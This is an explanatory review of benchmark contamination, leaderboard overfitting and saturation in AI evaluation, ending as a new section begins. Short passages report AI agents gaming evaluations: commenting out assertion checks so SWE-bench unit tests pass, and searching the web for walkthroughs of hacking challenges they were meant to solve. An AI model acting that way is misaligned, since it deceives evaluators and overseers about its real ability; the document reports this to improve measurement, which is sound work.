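# Benchmark contamination and gaming in AI evaluation, and the case for generated test problems that can be checked automatically

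## What a benchmark score is and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a grading rule that people use to compare AI systems. The system attempts each task, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is usually the percentage marked right. Leaderboards rank systems by this score. In MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, the grader only compares the letter the system chose with an answer key. Technology executives recite their MMLU scores to shareholders, according to Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the grader runs the submitted code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

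Newer benchmarks often test agents, which are models that can run commands, edit files or browse the web over many steps. An agent's score depends heavily on the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools), how much computation the evaluators allow, and how many attempts they count. Evaluators call the combined effort the elicitation budget.

The basic design is decades old. Developers can use a training set however they like, and models are ranked by their scores on a separate test set. In statistical theory, the test set should be kept from developers. Researchers put it on the internet instead, and for a long time this did little harm. On ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark central to the advances of the 2010s, models' absolute accuracies did not carry over to other datasets, but their ranking did. Hardt doubts that rankings of language models are as stable. These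 models train on large crawls of the web, so an evaluator cannot know how much of the test, or of similar material, a particular model has seen. A worse model may rank higher only because it trained on more of that material.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers use scores to guide their own work and to sell the result. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as a marketing lever because they guide selection and deployment. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States and found that most were comfortable using scores to compare models. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high one did not guarantee it. Product and policy staff often built internal tests because the public ones were too far from their own use. Academics were more satisfied with public benchmarks as a measure of research progress.

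Governments have also begun to rely on benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, calls automated benchmarks a common measurement instrument that is useful when an organization is short of time or expertise, and lists procurement specialists among the readers of the results. The European Union's AI Act puts any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk". The Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, calls for assessing these capabilities with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". A study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes doing this by condensing scores on existing benchmarks into a compact measure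 of capability, which would let errors in those scores affect a model's legal classification.

### Accident, selection and cheating

Contamination occurs when a model gets information about a test's answers, by accident or on purpose, other than through the ability being tested. Many authors use the word more narrowly. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) starts from an unintended overlap between training data and test data (D_train ∩ D_test ≠ ∅), but its list of cases also includes developers fine-tuning a model directly on a benchmark, which it describes as uncommon in industry.

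Test questions can get into training data by accident, without any real carelessness by developers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens, in which a crawler picks up the benchmark's own files, a blog post that works through the solutions, or training exercises mixed with benchmark-like questions. Developers can filter out the benchmarks they know about, but people copy test questions into other datasets under other names. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue that modern training corpora are so large that they are nearly certain to include some test items.

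A score can also rise without any leak if developers choose or tune models by their results on the same test that they then report. This inflation is called test overfitting. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 70%, and runs them all on a test of 100 questions. If their mistakes are independent, the scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best of the twenty will typically score about 78 or 79. The team can report that score accurately, but the model is no better than the other nineteen. The standard check is a second test that nobody has used for selection. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, has this check built in. Contestants measure their progress repeatedly against one set of data, and a different set, used once, decides the final ranking (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

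Gaming means deliberately raising a score without a matching gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. Deliberately training on a test's answers is both gaming and contamination. But a developer can also game a test without using its questions, by synthesizing similar examples, drilling the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, call this "benchmaxxing" and reserve "benchleaking" for cases where test items enter the training data.

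A benchmark score doesn't show whether or why it is inflated. Imagine three developers whose models all score ten points too high. One scraped a forum thread that happened to contain the answers, another reported the luckiest of fifty versions, and the third deliberately trained on the answer key. Their leaderboard entries look the same. The developer's own training records don't settle the matter either. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), when a fine-tuning dataset overlaps with the test, training loss falls and accuracy rises just as they would for a real improvement, whether or not the overlap was deliberate. Distinguishing overlap from real improvement requires an outside measurement, such as a withheld variant of the test.

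Some evaluators therefore leave motive out of their definitions of cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation define it as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is built, in a way that undermines the measurement. This definition suits an evaluator who wants a valid score. It is less useful for accusing a company of fraud, because fraud depends on what people knew and intended, and a suspicious score is only a reason to look for evidence of that.

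### Five routes for answer information

Contamination takes several forms, and no single remedy works against all of them. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies them by the remedy that fails against each. It distinguishes five routes by which information can reach a model, four through training and one during the test run. The four training routes carry information about the test item itself, the item's source material, the later event that settled its answer, or the wider population of similar items.

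**Direct** contamination is the familiar kind, in which test items and their answers are in the training data. Qin and colleagues found an example in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model (one not yet trained to be an assistant) from the Chinese company Baidu. They gave it a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. It produced more test questions, with answers, that were not in its input. For HumanEval, it reproduced 96% of the problems together with the benchmark's own reference solutions, in one case including the misspelling "examble"; DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The remedy is to hold the items out, either by keeping them private or by removing them from the training data. Paraphrases and translations of an item also count as direct contamination, even though filters that look for matching text miss them, because holding the item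 out would have prevented them too.

**Derivative** contamination occurs when a model has trained on the sources used to write a test. If researchers write a private clinical genomics benchmark from published case reports, a model trained on those reports can reproduce the link between a gene and a disease without having seen the question. Angulo and colleagues propose tracking where the items came from and writing questions whose answer no single source states.

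In **temporal** contamination, the model's training data includes the outcome it is asked to predict. For example, a question may ask the model to predict which gene causes a disease, using only the evidence available before the discovery. A model whose training data extends past the discovery can recall the answer instead. The remedy is to ask only about matters still unresolved when the training data ends, though outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's stated cutoff date.

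**Distributional** contamination is harder to identify. The items are new and private, but the model has practiced so many similar problems that it can skip the intended reasoning. It may solve new arithmetic word problems but fail when a tester renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a set of such harmless changes before scoring and publish results for both the original and the changed problems. A published generator, a program that produces new problems, can serve the same purpose. They concede that a gap between the two results is evidence of contamination, not proof, and they set no threshold. Leaving the threshold open seems right, because what counts as contamination depends on what the evaluator claims the test measures. Familiarity with a standard type of problem is a shortcut if the claim is about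 general reasoning, but close to the skill itself if the claim is about standard problems.

Finally, a model may have **acquired** the answer during the run. Hamin and Edelman found agents that searched the internet for walkthroughs of hacking challenges they were supposed to solve themselves. The answer may also be in the test environment, for instance in the version history of a code repository, or behind a security boundary that the agent manages to break. Evaluators can clean the environment, cut the network connection and read the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues offer no way to prevent an agent from breaking out, only monitoring from outside. Acquired contamination happens in a particular run of a particular model, so the makers of a benchmark cannot certify in advance that other people's scores will be free of it.

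Their main claim, which follows from this, is that a private test closes only the direct route. Private testing is a popular remedy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation program that keeps its datasets from developers to prevent contamination. But keeping a test private does not stop a model from drawing on case reports that are already public, outcomes it already knows or patterns it has already been drilled on. The claim is a little too strong for acquired answers, since an agent cannot find a private test on the web. But that protection lasts only as long as the test stays secret, and it does not cover answers left inside the test environment. Test overfitting, which is not one of the five routes, can also happen with a private test, because a developer who submits repeatedly still learns from each score. A private test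 also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out.

### What published reports disclose

A reader of a score would want to know which of the five routes the evaluator has closed. Angulo and colleagues audited how often reports provide this information in 41 documents: twelve system cards (the technical reports that developers publish alongside a model), twenty benchmark papers and nine third-party reports. Two outside coders, following a written manual, took the first capability score in the body of each document and recorded whether the text stated each of eight things about it fully, partly or not at all. Five of the eight were controls for the five routes.

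The disclosure rates are based on the 38 documents left after exclusions, none of which addressed all five routes. Only 5% fully described a control for direct contamination, the best-known kind. While 92% said something about elicitation budgets, only 13% reported them in full. The incomplete reports typically used a phrase like "standard internal evaluation stack", which no reader can look up. None of the twelve system cards fully described any of the eight items.

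These figures reflect only what developers reported, and a developer may well have run checks that it did not write up. A system card has limited space to cover dozens of evaluations, so some omissions are due to the format.

The coders also agreed poorly. Weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, while one coder who repeated some of the work agreed with their own earlier codes at 0.84. Part of the low agreement is an artifact of kappa, which drops sharply when nearly every answer is the same. The two items at 0.00, derivative and distributional controls, were almost always absent, and a companion measure less affected by such skew put agreement on them at 0.89 and 0.77. The coders did disagree about acquired contamination. Of the eighteen disagreements left after a clarification,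 ten were about whether the question applied to the document at all, and the share of documents disclosing a control could be anywhere from 0% to 45% depending on how the disputed codes are settled. The main finding, that no document covered all five, holds however they are settled, because the rate for derivative contamination is zero in every case.

### The grader's two errors

Even without contamination or gaming, a benchmark score can be inaccurate because of grading errors. A grader can pass a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection).

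Hamin and Edelman give an example of false acceptance from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. An agent commented out the assertion checks that its code was supposed to satisfy, and the unit tests passed. They call this grader gaming and, like Angulo and colleagues, distinguish it from contamination because the agent has learned nothing about the answer. It has only changed how the scorer treats its submission, so the scorer has to be fixed.

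One example of false rejection is a task in the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench that asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden test checks the pitch range of each voice, but the instructions give no ranges, so a piece that follows every instruction can still fail. Knowing that Bach's style calls for singable notes isn't enough to work out the exact limits. A defect like this also rewards contamination, because a model that has seen the test can know the limits. When Qin and colleagues asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions it had received for this task, its answer included all four ranges.

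## What repeated use does to a fixed test: theory and leaderboard records

Developers can gradually overfit to a fixed test as they reuse it, because each reported score gives them some information about its questions. Each time they keep the model version that scores best, part of its advantage may be luck on those particular questions. Over many such choices the luck adds up, and the score becomes a worse estimate of how the model would do on new questions of the same kind.

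A longer test reduces the gain from picking the luckiest of several equally good models, but doesn't remove it. Suppose 27 variants each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 500 questions instead of 100. The standard error of one score is then √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. If the variants' mistakes are independent, the top score will be about 4 points too high on average. Real variants share many mistakes, which shrinks the effect. If any two variants were both right or both wrong on 85% of the questions, instead of the 58% that independence implies, the top score would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

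### Fixed and adaptive choices

In statistical theory this is a mild case, because the 27 variants existed before anyone saw a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for k models fixed in advance and n test questions drawn independently from the population of interest:

Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The error grows roughly as √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of questions. With 27 models and 500 questions, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every score is within 8.4 points of its true value. With 27,000 models and the same number of questions, the margin rises only to 11.8 points.

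The guarantee fails once developers use earlier scores to design the next model, because the new model then depends on the test questions and the proof requires it to be independent of them. Blum and Hardt show how badly this can go wrong with an attack that needs no ability at the task. In a contest with n hidden yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. On average, the kept lists match the hidden answers very slightly more often than random guesses would, and the vote combines these slight advantages into a larger one.

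The final list beats chance by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 4,000 hidden answers, 400 random submissions should produce a score of about 57%, and 1,600 a score of about 64%. On any other questions, the list would do no better than chance. For models fixed in advance, going from 400 to 1,600 submissions would widen the margin of error by only about 7%.

Few developers would do this on purpose, but Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the strategy resembles the ordinary practice of combining models that did well on the test.

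### Releasing less information

As a remedy, Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that reports fewer scores. It relies on what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle: a researcher only cares whether a model beat the previous best. Under their rule, the Ladder, the organizer first picks a step size η, then computes each submission's error rate on the test. If this is lower than the team's previous best by more than η, the leaderboard displays the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it keeps displaying the old one. Someone who submits random lists mostly gets the same number back, so they learn little about which lists to include in a vote.

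The Ladder's guarantee holds for any strategy and any number of submissions. With high probability, over k submissions scored on n test examples, the displayed best error stays within a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best. The proof counts the models that the feedback could lead to. Because an error rate lies between 0 and 1 and the Ladder shows only improvements larger than a step size η, the displayed value can improve at most about 1/η times, so a short string of bits can describe the whole history of feedback. This limits how many different models could come next, and the ordinary bound can cover all of them at once. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard rule can guarantee a gap between the displayed and true best error below the order of √(log k / n).

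The drawback is that a team learns nothing about a submission that fails to improve on its best. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable because, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can return accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

The worst-case guarantee is also very loose on small tests. For 27 submissions and 500 questions, the explicit form of the bound allows an error of roughly 40 percentage points. The method did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its step size from the data. Under their attack on 4,000 simulated labels, the Ladder's scores stayed within ordinary chance variation, while scores under Kaggle's rule, which reports nearly exact results, drifted well away from the truth. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The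 Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, though this competition had shown little overfitting.

The rule assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the rule that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

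Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout*, instead let the analyst ask about any model but make the answers deliberately imprecise. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the procedure, called Thresholdout, which computes a model's result on both the training data and the held-out test. If the two results are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the test. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with random noise added and counts that answer towards a fixed limit.

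The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which requires that the answers would be almost as likely if any single test example were replaced. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proves that conclusions reached this way also hold for the population the data came from. According to *The Generic Holdout*, a sample of n examples can support exponentially many questions in n if the analyst fixes them in advance, about n if the analyst adapts naively, and about n² with the reusable holdout. The 2014 paper also describes a method that supports nearly exponentially many adaptive questions, but Blum and Hardt note that it is not computationally efficient.

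Both remedies need an organizer who keeps the answers and controls the feedback. Neither guarantee applies to a developer who has downloaded MMLU, because that developer can get exact scores for every checkpoint of every model, as often as it likes. Thresholdout has a further problem with language models. It treats a gap between training and test results as a sign of overfitting, which makes sense only if both samples come from the same population. Language models are trained on web crawls and tested on exam questions, so the gap could have many other causes.

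### The Kaggle record

If ordinary developers overfitted as badly as the worst case allows, Kaggle's archives should show it. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public scores that contestants could see with the private scores that decided the winner in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed nearly equal. The most popular of these, about predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions without a large gap between the two scores. The exception was a robotics competition whose organizers confirmed that they had not split the test data at random.

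Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the best 10% by public score. They sometimes found a small gap between public and private scores. In a competition run for the insurer Allstate, public accuracy was about 1 point higher than private accuracy.

They also computed how probable each submission's gap would be under a random split of the test. Improbable gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, as one would expect if contestants were adapting to the public scores. But the Allstate test had almost 200,000 examples, enough to make even a trivial gap improbable. Some overfitting probably happened, but it had little effect on the scores.

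Five of the accuracy competitions had larger average gaps. All but the robotics competition had small test sets. One had a public set of 90 examples, two had private sets of 209 and 100, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers and suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test that people will reuse. That is fair for Kaggle, but many language-model benchmarks are closer in size to the outliers than to the typical competition. MATH-500, a widely used mathematics benchmark, for example, has 500 problems.

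Other leaderboard records show a similar pattern, with exceptions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of competitions, found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though with considerable variance. In a contest on Higgs boson data, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had said it was adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. For a language task, *MS MARCO* (2021) checked a search engine leaderboard against private queries. The top public entry had an expected rank of third or fourth on those queries, but there were only 45 of them, so the drop could easily be noise.

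Kaggle also discourages overfitting. Contestants never see the test answers, the platform limits how often they can submit, and anyone who tunes too closely to the public score will do worse on the private one that decides the contest. A company that publishes its own benchmark results faces no such private test. The Kaggle record is therefore good evidence that a large test can stay reliable after thousands of submissions under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about small public benchmarks that developers score themselves.

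### Similar models, similar luck

Mania and colleagues suggest that the damage has been so small because competing models tend to make the same mistakes. The standard bound treats every model as a separate chance to get lucky. But if two models get nearly the same questions right and wrong, a test that happens to favor one also favors the other, so adding the second barely raises the chance of a lucky score.

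They measured this on 66 image classifiers built for ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. By the standard calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to test 257,397 models with 95% confidence that every measured accuracy is within 1 percentage point of the true value. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. For models found by an automated search on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, pairs agreed about 97.5% of the time and the number rose ten- to twelvefold.

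These figures are for models fixed in advance. For models chosen adaptively, Mania and colleagues prove an improvement only if the models a developer might try are similar enough to one another. They leave open whether the high similarity is peculiar to image classification, and they don't regard similarity as the whole explanation. Blum and Hardt had suggested that researchers who use a test only to check whether they have beaten the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Mania and colleagues also cite work that found a test with many possible labels harder to overfit than one with two.

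Shared luck also helps explain why rankings can hold up when absolute scores don't, as happened with ImageNet. If a set of questions happens to be easy for one model, it is probably easy for the others too, so all their scores are too high by about the same amount.

### Private testing on a chat leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard now run by a company called Arena, has no fixed questions to memorize. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in games, turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the decisive votes between them.

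Selection can still inflate a rating if a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that this was happening. In battles collected from the site between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 anonymous variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories, and infer from this that only some developers knew private testing was possible. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference, according to a statement from the site quoted by Willison (2025).

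Singh and colleagues disagree with the leaderboard's operators about how much this practice raises a model's rating. They simulated it, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. They also entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on the real leaderboard twice under different names. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

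Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with the real leaderboard, because it drew ratings from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. The two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. The operators estimated that the best of 50 identical variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would fade as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the simulation confused the bias of picking the variant with the luckiest score with the legitimate use of a benchmark to pick a variant that people truly prefer.

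The operators are right about the distinction, and a rough calculation supports their estimate. Against evenly matched opponents, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would come out about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes, it would come out about 22 points too high. These are small differences in quality, since a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of votes. But headlines report rank, and the leaderboard is so crowded that luck of this size can move an entry several places. Four models fall within the 17-point gap between two copies of the same model.

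Fresh votes help only to the extent that they outnumber or replace the old ones, and they don't remove the other advantages of private testing. Developers who supply a model through their own interface also receive the prompts that visitors type. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of collected prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also fine-tuned a model on mixtures with increasing amounts of such data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show a gain on the leaderboard itself. That is true, but one would expect tuning to a test to produce a large gain on arena-style prompts and little elsewhere.

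Part of the dispute is over what counts as an open model. Arena said that Singh and colleagues had put the share for open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Their paper reports that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models that publish only their weights received another 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure. In response to the charge of favoritism, Arena said that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the rules for pre-release testing had been public since March 2024. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

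Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy as of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, all developers may test several variants before release, and Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Arena also promises a public list of retired models. But developers still receive the results of anonymous tests privately. Singh and colleagues had called for every score to be published permanently. Without that, readers can't tell how many variants a developer tested to arrive at the one they see.

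### When a test stops separating the best models

Overfitting makes a score too high, while saturation makes it uninformative, because the best models all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. For each they took the scores of the five best models, from s₁ at the top to s₅, and asked whether the spread was large compared with the uncertainty:

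SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff ), where n_eff = √n

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five are close together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if its index is 0.7 or higher. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of 0.9 or higher.

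The index can be high even when models haven't mastered the task. On LiveBench, a benchmark that its makers update regularly to limit contamination, the index was 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and better models may end it.

The ordinary standard error divides by the number of questions, n, but the formula for the index divides by √n, so it treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had 32. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. The table gives the index for their five worked examples, followed by the value the formula gives with the ordinary standard error.

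| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published index | Index with ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The two versions of the index rank the benchmarks in nearly the same order but often classify them differently. Akhtar and colleagues report the same pattern for the full set, where the two rankings have a correlation of 0.92 but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same one of five saturation levels. The ordinary version also gives MATH-500 a low index, even though the first and fifth models differ by five questions, which is within normal statistical error. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks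 are more saturated than others, but its count of 29 depends heavily on a convention.

Akhtar and colleagues name age and test size as the most consistent predictors of saturation, but the evidence on age is weaker than that suggests. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend alone was not statistically significant. Age did stand out in a regression that included the other properties. The finding about size follows partly from how the index is calculated, since a larger n reduces the standard error, which lowers the index regardless of how the models perform. An effect of age would fit the idea that developers gradually tune to a familiar test, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that models improve and old tests were easier. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't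 identify the cause.

They also conclude that keeping test data private gives no clear protection, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on it alone. The advice may well be sound, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because 56 of the benchmarks were public and only four were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, an exact test on the counts would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold for significance. A larger sample would not settle the matter either. Private tests are meant to stop leaks from inflating scores, and models that really learn the task will saturate a test whether or not it has leaked.

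The study provides limited evidence about tests that a program could generate. Fourteen of the benchmarks were templated, meaning that their questions follow fixed patterns such as "What is the capital of ...?". Their saturation did not differ significantly from that of the other 46 (p = 0.10), and templating had no reliable effect in the regression. But a templated benchmark can still be a fixed list of questions that everyone has seen, so the comparison doesn't test whether drawing new instances for each evaluation would help. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also recent, and Akhtar and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion from them.

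## Experiments that put test questions into training data

Researchers can measure how much leaked questions raise a score by deliberately adding test questions to the training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained without them. If everything else is the same, any difference in score larger than chance must come from the added questions.

### Copies of the MATH test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* using MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained each model on 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, which is about the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of computation. The training text was filtered web pages mixed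 with anywhere from 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test. Extra copies replaced web text, so the total length stayed the same.

With 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models solved hardly any more problems than models trained without it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though those copies were a smaller share of their training text. However, these were very large amounts of test data. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's.

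The models had memorized the solutions word for word. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to nearly zero, the same as for uncontaminated models. This is good evidence of memorization but a poor test of whether contamination can also teach some mathematics, because models this small can solve almost no MATH problems anyway.

Contamination affected the models well before it affected their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the reference solutions. They fitted the curve

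L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation used in training and E is the loss that would remain however much computation a developer spent. For clean models E was 3.594. A single copy of the test was enough to bring almost every model below that value, so by this reckoning one copy is worth more than unlimited computation. But this extends a curve fitted to five small models out to infinity, and the lower loss from one copy didn't help the models solve problems.

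A model's ability to recite a solution also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks something other than the most likely next token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, they fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about 2 for lightly contaminated ones.

Long solutions suffered most. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the probability of reproducing a solution of T tokens as

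P(T) ≈ exp( −b(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) )

Here b is a constant risk of error per token, while A and α (not the α of the earlier curve) describe a risk that shrinks as the model gets further into the solution. If b is 0.01 and the second term is negligible, the model recites 100 tokens without error 37% of the time, but 400 tokens only 2% of the time. If b is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the probability levels off, and the model can recite a solution of any length. A higher temperature lowers the effective α and can stop the probability from levelling off.

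Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for this reason. That goes too far, because none of their models could solve MATH without training on its test questions, so the experiment can't show how far a capable, uncontaminated model's score would fall at the same temperature. They also trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies. They found that a grading error in a widely used evaluation program had caused it to reject about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions.

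### Dilution and later training

Multiple-choice tests are easier to contaminate. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models on questions from seven benchmarks, repeating some groups of questions more often than others and holding back 10,000 questions. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 52% of the held-back questions, 68% of those it had seen four times and 95% of those it had seen 144 times. Four copies probably raised the score this much because the right option only has to become more likely than a few others, whereas a MATH solution requires a long run of correct tokens.

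More training on fresh text weakens the effect. When Bordt and colleagues trained a small model on 15 times the compute-efficient amount of text, 12 copies of each test question spread throughout made no detectable difference. In another run they inserted the copies early, and the model later forgot even questions that had appeared 144 times. It didn't fully forget them if the later training kept reusing the same training text.

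They found much the same in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding four copies of four benchmarks to its training data raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but the model lost 87% of that gain over the next 13% of its remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the forgetting result, except that questions repeated 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage. Those questions may just have been easier. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 8 billion parameters memorize a text less well when it is a smaller share of the training data.

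An accidental leak early in a very long training run may therefore have little effect on the score. But a developer can't confirm this from the score at the end of pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), because later training can bring the effect back. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) added five copies of two tests, GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MBPP (beginner-level Python tasks), to the start of a 25-billion-token training run. At the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. After further training on separate, clean practice problems, the contaminated models led by more than 2 points in all but one comparison, and by 4 points at most.

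When that further training consisted of imitating worked solutions, the lead appeared only on the contaminated tests. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, there was also a smaller lead on related tests that the models hadn't seen. These differences are small, so their consistency across models and tests is more persuasive than any single gap. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which gives the gap between two models a standard error of up to about 2 points, and Kocyigit and Yildirim didn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

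Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, but raised it for models that had seen more, because those models were forgetting memorized solutions faster than they were learning mathematics. This is compatible with Kocyigit and Yildirim's result, since they used only five copies and compared contaminated models with clean ones, not with the same models before fine-tuning.

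A model has less time to forget test questions added late in training. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Clean data alone could produce a higher average, 61.2%, but that took 1.2 million examples.

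### Rewordings and word-overlap filters

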